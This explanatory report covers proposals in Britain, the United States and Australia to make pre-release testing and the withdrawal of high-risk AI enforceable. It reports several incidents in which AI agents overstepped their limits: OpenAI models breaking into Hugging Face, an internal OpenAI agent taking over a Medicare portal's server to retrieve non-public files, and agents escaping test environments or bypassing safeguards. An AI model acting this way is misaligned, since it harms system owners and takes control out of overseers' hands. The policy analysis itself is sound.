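# Safety testing before launch and withdrawal after it: proposals for enforceable oversight of high-risk AI

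## Voluntary oversight and why enforceable duties are now proposed

Enforceable oversight of high-risk artificial intelligence (AI) gives a public authority the legal power to require tests of an AI product before its launch, and to restrict it or order it off the market afterwards. "High-risk" here means AI that a law or proposal subjects to stricter duties because of its use, such as choosing whom to hire, or its capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Regulators have long had similar powers over medicines and aircraft. The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, and some American states have passed narrower laws. But in Britain, in Australia and at federal level in the United States, government testers still have access to the most capable models only because their developers agree to it. Proposals in two British parliamentary reports, and a planned Australian law, would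 make some of this cooperation compulsory.

### One system from design to retirement

The history of a product that ranks job applications, for example, starts before anyone involved is thinking about hiring. A developer, meaning an organisation that trains a model or builds a system, decides to train a general-purpose model. At this design stage, it chooses what data and how much computing power to use, and which abilities to aim for. Training then produces the AI model, a network that is essentially a very large file of numbers that turn an input into an output. An overseer could already ask for notice of large training runs or for a written safety plan, although there is little to test yet.

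Next, the developer's staff use the model internally to write code and run experiments, and they set it large numbers of practice tasks for further training and evaluation. Although the public cannot yet use the model, it may well have access to the internet. A law that applies only from launch would not cover anything that goes wrong in these months.

Most proposals concentrate on release. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating the model or product before release. Prior approval is stricter, because the developer may not release it until a regulator has agreed. Suppose a developer releases its model, and a second company licenses it, adds instructions, a database of CVs and an interface for recruiters, and sells the result to employers. That product is an AI system, which means a product or service that uses one or more models for some purpose. The employer who runs it is the deployer.

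Testing a model and testing a whole system can reveal different problems. Testers can measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks without knowing who will buy it. But whether the hiring product ranks older applicants unfairly depends on the whole system, including the instructions, the CVs and the score below which recruiters stop reading. Thousands of systems may also use the same model, so a fault in it can affect all of them. An order against the hiring product does not affect the model or its other uses.

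After launch, both companies keep changing their products, but a test result describes only the version tested. Oversight at this stage consists of post-market monitoring (the organised collection of evidence about a product's behaviour after launch), incident reports and new tests after a substantial update. When the developer eventually retires the model, the employer has to move to another one and may need to keep records in case a rejected applicant complains.

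A regulator may want to bring that end forward. Withdrawal stops further supply, so that no new employer can buy the hiring product. Recall also retrieves or disables the copies that users already have. For a model that runs on its developer's own servers, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, since the developer can cut everyone off at once. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer can take the file off its website but has no practical way to recall the copies on other people's machines.

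### What developers agreed to

Britain's approach dates from a white paper of March 2023, in which the Conservative government set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. It proposed no AI regulator or AI law. Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, using the powers they already had. A company that ignored a principle faced no penalty unless it also broke an older law, such as the Equality Act. This leaves a gap in oversight of the hiring product. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found in July 2023 that "large swathes" of the economy had little or no regulation of this kind, and gave recruitment as an example, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

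Governments relied on promises from companies to oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and there is no inspector or penalty. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

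The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, tests models with developers' consent and has no regulatory powers. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to give it access to models before release. By spring 2024, Politico was reporting that AISI could not get access to some of them. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government which models AISI had tested, whether developers had refused any changes, and who had denied access and why. Publicity was the only sanction the committee could suggest. The responsible ministry did not reply when Computer Weekly asked whether AISI had tested every model that companies had agreed to provide.

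The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, which lets testers measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. Staff from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

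This access is substantial, and it is the best argument for voluntary oversight. Voluntary oversight is weaker after a bad test result. NIST describes the outcome as "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement includes no duty to delay a launch and no penalty for a developer that declines to take part. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a May 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether the actual terms are stricter.

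Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that an agency that calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" is not an independent examiner. She proposed a network of independent laboratories with stable funding and their own computing power. DeepLearning.AI opposed compulsory government tests, arguing that they would slow American developers against foreign rivals and might help large companies shut out open-source competitors.

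### The British bill that did not arrive

In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful AI systems, because voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". The Commons committee asked the government to specify what would trigger legislation, but a general election interrupted the process.

Labour won that election, in July 2024, after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI. In the King's Speech later that month, which sets out a government's programme, the new government undertook to seek suitable legislation but named no bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

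Early in 2025 ministers delayed the bill, reportedly to stay aligned with the new US administration. By the middle of that year Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. The testing law never reached Parliament, and AISI continued to work by invitation. The duty that ministers dropped was fairly modest, since by Kyle's account the law would mainly have required companies to do what they had already said they would do.

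### What the White House adopted, May to August 2026

Press accounts of American policy in these months contradict one another, so it helps to separate the signed text from the reporting. In early May The New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order on vetting new models before release. Hatheway, summarising that report, noted that a review would not necessarily block a model, while DeepLearning.AI described an order that would make approval compulsory. President Donald Trump then abandoned a signing planned for 21 May, saying that he feared for America's lead. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the abandoned draft as giving the government up to 90 days to review a model, and The Next Web calls the same 90 days mandatory. The disagreement has no legal consequence because Trump never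 signed that version.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House,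 2026), repeats this point.

Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to the "other trusted partners". The order sets no interval between that release and the public launch. Several reports also misdescribe this 30-day period. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that developers have up to 30 days to submit models before public release. The order's capability test covers only cyberattack and defence, so the hiring product and its possible unfairness fall outside it.

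Less is certain about the framework that followed. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official told reporters that it was complete by the deadline but would not disclose its contents. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia reviewed it in Washington on 4 August. Forlini described the document they saw as a current draft and could not say whether it was final, but Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. The administration said it had no plans to publish the framework, so developers who were not at the review could not know which models it covered. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

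Meanwhile, the US government had found a way to stop a model without any AI law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to the German broadcaster DW, which also reported that the government had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. These actions are consistent with section 3(c), which restricts only what that section authorises, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing powers intact. Testing was therefore voluntary for American developers, but the government could use trade law to halt supply of a model abruptly, and it had published no standard they could follow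 to avoid this.

### The incidents that weakened confidence

Voluntary cooperation depends on companies knowing what their models are doing and promptly telling the people affected. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the activity during which this happened as an evaluation. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that the intrusion went on for days and that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was over. Forlini wrote that Anthropic later confirmed three comparable break-ins by its own models.

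The case that led a government to plan a law had smaller effects and was much better documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions and retrieved public and non-public files.

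OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office first heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

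The harm appears to have been slight. The portal holds statistics on matters such as spending. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and said investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information, though they were still investigating. He complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government and did so in an unacceptable manner (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

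The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reached much the same view. It judged the first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and recommended that ministers consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed times. The reviewers still regarded cooperation as the foundation of Australia's cyber security, but wanted "meaningful consequences" alongside it. They also criticised the government's procedures, which suited malicious hackers and worked poorly for this new kind of incident. A duty on OpenAI to report sooner would not by itself have ensured that anyone read the email.

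Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself created no new duty and that the legislation is due in 2027. Its drafters will have to consider AI used internally, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was in internal use, and a test required only for products on their way to market might not have covered it.

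## British proposals for prior approval and a power to stop

Britain's government has announced no equivalent of the planned Australian law, although two parliamentary committees have asked for new legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House of Parliament, did so on 14 September 2026 in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (the Business Committee) followed on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Both committees recommend that a public authority be able to stop a dangerous product, but ministers are free to refuse.

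### Prior approval to protect human rights

Most of the harms that worried the Joint Committee on Human Rights come from systems already in use. Witnesses described software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. They also described cameras that recognise faces in public places without consent, and sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. People harmed by such systems may not know that AI was involved, which makes it hard for them to complain.

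The committee explains in its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that British law deals with these systems mainly once they are in use. If the hiring product ranks older applicants unfairly, a rejected applicant may have a claim against the employer, but no regulator could have tested the product beforehand or kept it off the market. Computer Weekly reported from the committee's hearings that the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot approve or refuse a new AI product in advance.

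One member of the committee, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, compared AI with pharmaceuticals, another big industry that can do enormous good and a lot of damage. She said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Her comparison supports having a regulator more clearly than it supports approval of each product. A medicine has a fixed composition, but an AI company may change its product every few weeks, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval.

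The committee wants an AI Bill whose duties increase with risk. Uses such as shopping, planning social events and simple administrative tasks would carry few duties, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. A system that poses a high risk of harm to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy it. For the hiring product, this would cover both the vendor who provides it and the employer who deploys it. The wording Rijo quotes does not make clear whether one approval would cover every employer who buys the product. A regulator that had to approve each customer's use separately would have far more work, but it would also see the settings and CVs that can make the same software fair in one company and unfair in another.

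The approval proposal is stricter than EU law, which lets the makers of many high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said that no country yet had a "fit for purpose" approach to AI. The committee nevertheless called the EU's AI Act a possible "point of departure" for the due diligence duties it proposes. These would require every company in the supply chain to look for and prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. The duties would be heavier for companies with more influence over the system and for graver risks. The committee found that developers can currently pass responsibility too easily to deployers, who often know less about the system.

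A single independent regulator, set up by statute, would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish breaches. Rijo adds that it could take systems off the market. Parliament would put broad principles in the Act and leave the detail to the codes, which a regulator can update faster than Parliament can amend a law. The committee also wants stronger rules on automated decisions and warned that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" is not meaningful human involvement. An employer could not avoid those rules by having a recruiter click through the hiring product's rankings.

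The committee would ban some uses of AI outright. It suggests subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate uses of profiling or biometric data, and it wants a public consultation on the exact list. It would also ban developing or providing very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including AI with "the capacity to evade effective human control". Its examples are artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence, terms for AI that would match or far exceed people at most intellectual work.

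That ban would be much harder to apply than the others. An inspector can find out what a face-recognition camera is for, but a ban on development has to take effect before there is a model to inspect. It therefore needs a rule that a developer can apply before training begins, such as a limit on computing power. A law that relied on tests of the finished model would catch it only after the development the committee wants to prevent.

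### Ten gaps in the control of frontier models

The Business Committee was reacting to different incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards. It argued that such incidents damage trust and that distrust will slow the adoption of AI across the economy. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculated that at the top of that range the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These figures estimate the value of adopting AI, but not how much of that value a safety law would secure.

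The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and several of them depend on one another. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so there is no agreed point at which a model fails a test. AISI has no statutory right of access to models. No independent body has to verify what developers claim about safety, and developers need not produce evidence of safety before release. No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment, so AISI's present position is roughly one of access without a power to halt. An authority given that power without a right of access would have to rely on the developer's own account of its model.

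If AISI finds that a new model can break into a well-defended network, and the developer replies that its safeguards will prevent misuse, the developer currently decides whether to launch. The committee singled out cases where "public and company safety assessments differ" as ones that voluntary cooperation cannot resolve. It concluded that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

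A duty to produce evidence before release would also shift the burden of proof from the authority, which otherwise has to find the danger, to the developer, which would have to show why the model is safe enough. The duty would amount to prior approval only if the developer also had to wait for an answer before launching. If it could submit its evidence and launch on the planned day, the authority would have to read the evidence quickly and use its power to stop when something looked wrong.

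The committee also found too few controls on training, the internal use of unreleased models, and their containment (the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment). Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and employees who report dangers have too little protection. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, and better liability and redress.

It argued that a single law would probably not be enough. Alongside targeted rules for known risks, it suggested that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It called for a government strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

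### Which systems each proposal would catch

The hiring product would very probably need approval under the Joint Committee on Human Rights' scheme, because it affects equality and EU law already treats hiring as high-risk. The Business Committee's ten gaps mostly concern frontier models, so powers designed to fill them might not cover a product that a small company built on a model released months earlier. The vendor could still come under a general duty to prevent harm, and a rejected applicant might benefit from a framework of digital rights, but both would probably take effect after the harm, without requiring approval before sale. Much the same applies to face recognition and the profiling of prisoners, which can do damage without exceptional capabilities.

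The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal would have needed prior approval on human rights grounds only if the law counted internal use as deployment and someone had foreseen that an agent researching medical spending posed a high risk to human rights. The Business Committee treats internal use as a separate gap, so its proposals fit this case much better.

A frontier model that is unusually good at cyberattack is a less clear case. The Business Committee plainly had such models in mind. The Joint Committee on Human Rights would classify models as well as systems, and an attack that shut down a hospital would affect people's rights. But a regulator that judged each product by its stated use could easily let through a general-purpose model sold as an office assistant.

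Open-weight models are a problem for both schemes. The Business Committee noted that Chinese developers in particular are releasing more of them, and acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A foreign developer that publishes a model online may have no British office or customers, and so little reason to obey a British order. Prior approval based on use has an advantage here, because the vendor who builds the model into a hiring product and the employer who runs it may both be in Britain, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads the same model.

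The government's abandoned plans were closer to the frontier approach. In evidence published by UK Parliament in October 2025, a witness complained that ministers had described the scope of their promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

### AI developers and the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, already in Parliament, could give ministers some of these powers sooner. It would update the rules that protect essential services, such as energy, against cyberattacks and other disruption. It was unclear at first how far the bill applied to AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a "relevant digital service". Her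 stated purpose was to find out whether the definition included large language models and chatbots.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" developing AI to assess and manage its risks. He promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled a new clause.

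The clause would reach AI developers through their customers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill as critical suppliers, wherever the developer is based. The same could happen with a product built on an open-weight model, even if the model's developer has no contract with the company using it. Ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require them to test their models, and could impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

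Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a milder account, in which the amendment would help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats. The two accounts are compatible, since investigators need powers of inspection. But a power drafted for investigations could also support routine testing, and much will depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act. The government has said it will consult industry on these rules. Smith objected that the government had introduced such a broad power at the last stage for substantive amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

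The clause would give Britain its first legal means of making a frontier developer undergo tests, but it would fall well short of what either committee wants. It would not cover systems unrelated to essential services, such as the hiring product. A power to require a test is also of limited use unless somebody can act on the result.

*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the same bill is more drastic. It would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in an AI security or operational emergency. Such an order could work quickly on servers in Britain but could not switch off a model running in an American data centre.

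None of this was law in late November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

### The government's case against a testing law

Ministers kept their options open for much of the autumn. Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He was firmer at Labour's conference, where he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. He therefore refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

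Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that John Buyers, an AI specialist at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from copyright owners, but that is not a state ban. A shortage of British data centres also would not protect the public from a model that a foreign company trained abroad.

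The deadline for answering the Joint Committee on Human Rights has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He argued that American and Chinese companies build the frontier models, and that they might keep their newest models out of Britain if it alone put legal conditions on them. Britain's rules would then apply to nobody, and it would lose tools it needs to defend itself against other people's AI (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

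There is some evidence for this. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, according to Smith. She used these figures in October to argue against the government's cyber clause. But Britain had no testing law, so something else must account for its 7%. The higher European figure is consistent with Reynolds's warning, though the EU has other digital laws besides the AI Act, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. Even in the EU, most models arrived without extra delay. Strict rules may therefore keep some releases out of a country or delay them by weeks, but these figures give no reason to think it would lose frontier AI altogether.

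Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law, as it did in June when American export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Constantin, citing The Guardian, reports that officials have a narrower worry, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. That access is valuable. AISI found, for instance, that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. A developer might hesitate to show an unfinished model to a government that could use the results to block its launch. But the same worry is also an argument against the voluntary system, because developers can discourage a law they dislike by threatening to stop cooperating.

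Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imports. This would work if developers wanted British sales enough to accept the terms. A legal duty to allow the tests that AISI already performs by agreement would add little burden for a willing developer, but a power to delay a launch for months could do its business a lot of harm, especially if its rivals launched elsewhere in the meantime. Reynolds's argument is therefore much stronger against a long approval process than against a right of access.

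It also fits poorly with the October clause, under which ministers could require foreign developers to test their models. The government can answer that the clause concerns suppliers to essential services, while Reynolds rejected a general duty to test models before release. But in either case, a developer that disliked British tests could avoid them by refusing to supply British customers, and an energy company may need the best defensive tools more than most customers do.

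### Independent access and a G20 agreement

The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, called for testing before release in a speech at the Doha Forum, a conference in Qatar. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she addressed developers in both America and China. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She wanted her recommendations to cover open-weight models too.

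Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli wanted developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and that she compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. The law requires assessment in those industries, but Metreweli appealed to the developers themselves. She therefore supported the committees on the need for independent tests without necessarily endorsing a British statute.

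She also contrasted AISI's annual funding of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI, which she put at more than £2 trillion a year. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because AISI does not have to examine everything this money buys. But the budget does constrain the committees' plans. An institute of that size may be able to test a few dozen frontier models a year, but it could hardly also approve every high-risk system that British employers, police forces and prisons want to use.

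Ministers would rather act through the G20, the group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. They propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes will include technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Common rules would give developers no reason to avoid Britain in particular. Executives from Meta and Microsoft appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies would also welcome more consistent standards worldwide.

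A compact would be difficult to achieve because the United States and China would both have to agree. One that the Trump administration could sign might well be as voluntary as its own testing framework, which would leave Britain with much the same arrangements as now. Britain has also been slow to carry out the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which it has signed but not ratified. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the new bill to give the convention full effect.

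The Business Committee also supports an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency to secure one. It differs from Reynolds over whether Britain should legislate in the meantime. According to Business Quarter, Burnham's plans leave the government free to introduce protections before the negotiations end.

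## Proposals in the United States and Australia

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, although British ministers doubt that one country can usefully regulate it by itself. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills with stronger powers, including compulsory tests and emergency shutdown orders. Congress has passed none of these bills, and several would override the state laws.

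### State laws without a power to block

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model. The report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. The attorney general can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

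The California Legislature's *SB 53* also covers models that a company uses only internally. It requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it exempts these reports and incident reports from California's public records law. Officials may therefore learn about a danger that journalists cannot discover through records requests.

New York sets a shorter deadline. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further in checking what companies say about themselves, as the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

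None of these duties lets an official block a release. A Californian developer whose report describes a serious risk can still launch its model the same day if the report is accurate and the company has followed its own safety framework. An Illinois auditor may later find that a developer broke its own rules, but by then the company may have launched several models. The three laws also do not cover the hiring product, because its vendor does not train frontier models.

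The limits of these laws reflect what state legislatures were willing to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Leading developers can probably comply with such laws cheaply. The laws are most useful for holding a company to its promises and obtaining information it would rather not disclose.

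### A compulsory test at the Department of Energy

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the federal government to do the testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to submit systems exceeding a set amount of computing power for testing before putting them on the market. The department would evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

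A developer would therefore have to take the test before launch, but would not have to pass it. It could submit a model, receive an alarming result and release it anyway, unless the department also had the power to block the release. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it". On that description, the bill would turn something like CAISI's voluntary evaluations into a legal duty, under a different department.

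In a September 2026 letter, the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. They cited recent break-ins by AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had not reached a vote, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### The Great American AI Act draft

A different approach relies on private auditors. On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his executive order, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Sponsors publish a discussion draft to get comments before they introduce a bill, so it has no formal standing in Congress.

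The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would also have had to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI, to check whether they followed their framework and whether it was good enough. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, roughly what Britain spends on AISI.

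The summary lists no power to halt a dangerous model. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal or state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. An injunction might delay a launch that broke the developer's own framework. It would be much less useful against a dangerous model that complied with a weak framework.

Most of the criticism concerned preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. For three years, the draft would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Its sponsors argued that transparency and auditing standards should be federal, and their draft would have let state attorneys general help enforce them. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational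 mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Some conservatives also objected, including the Republican congressman Chip Roy, who called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft's provisions on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed preemption and strengthened the auditing and reporting rules. The campaign group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the draft in June, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9925 on 23 July and referred to two committees.

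The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would place more duties on larger developers. The lowest tier includes anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish a report by the time each new model launches. They would also have to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

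Large developers, which have revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and be audited annually. About every three months, they would have to send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months and could see unredacted documents and question staff.

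The verifier would have to judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A verifier could accept more danger from a model expected to help develop new medicines than from one used mostly to write advertisements. The principle is sensible but hard to apply consistently, because the verifier would have to estimate a model's benefits before anyone has seen them, as well as the risk of disasters that may never happen.

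A bad report would not stop a launch by itself. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to correct the faults, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the plan was adequate. During that time the developer could keep supplying the model, even though both it and the under secretary would know about the problem. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

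The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could be narrow, for example stopping supply to certain customers or allowing it only with specified safeguards. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also apply to modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it by slightly retraining the model and renaming it.

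The process has two steps:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
- A final order needs a written finding with reasons and evidence. It lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on the current facts.

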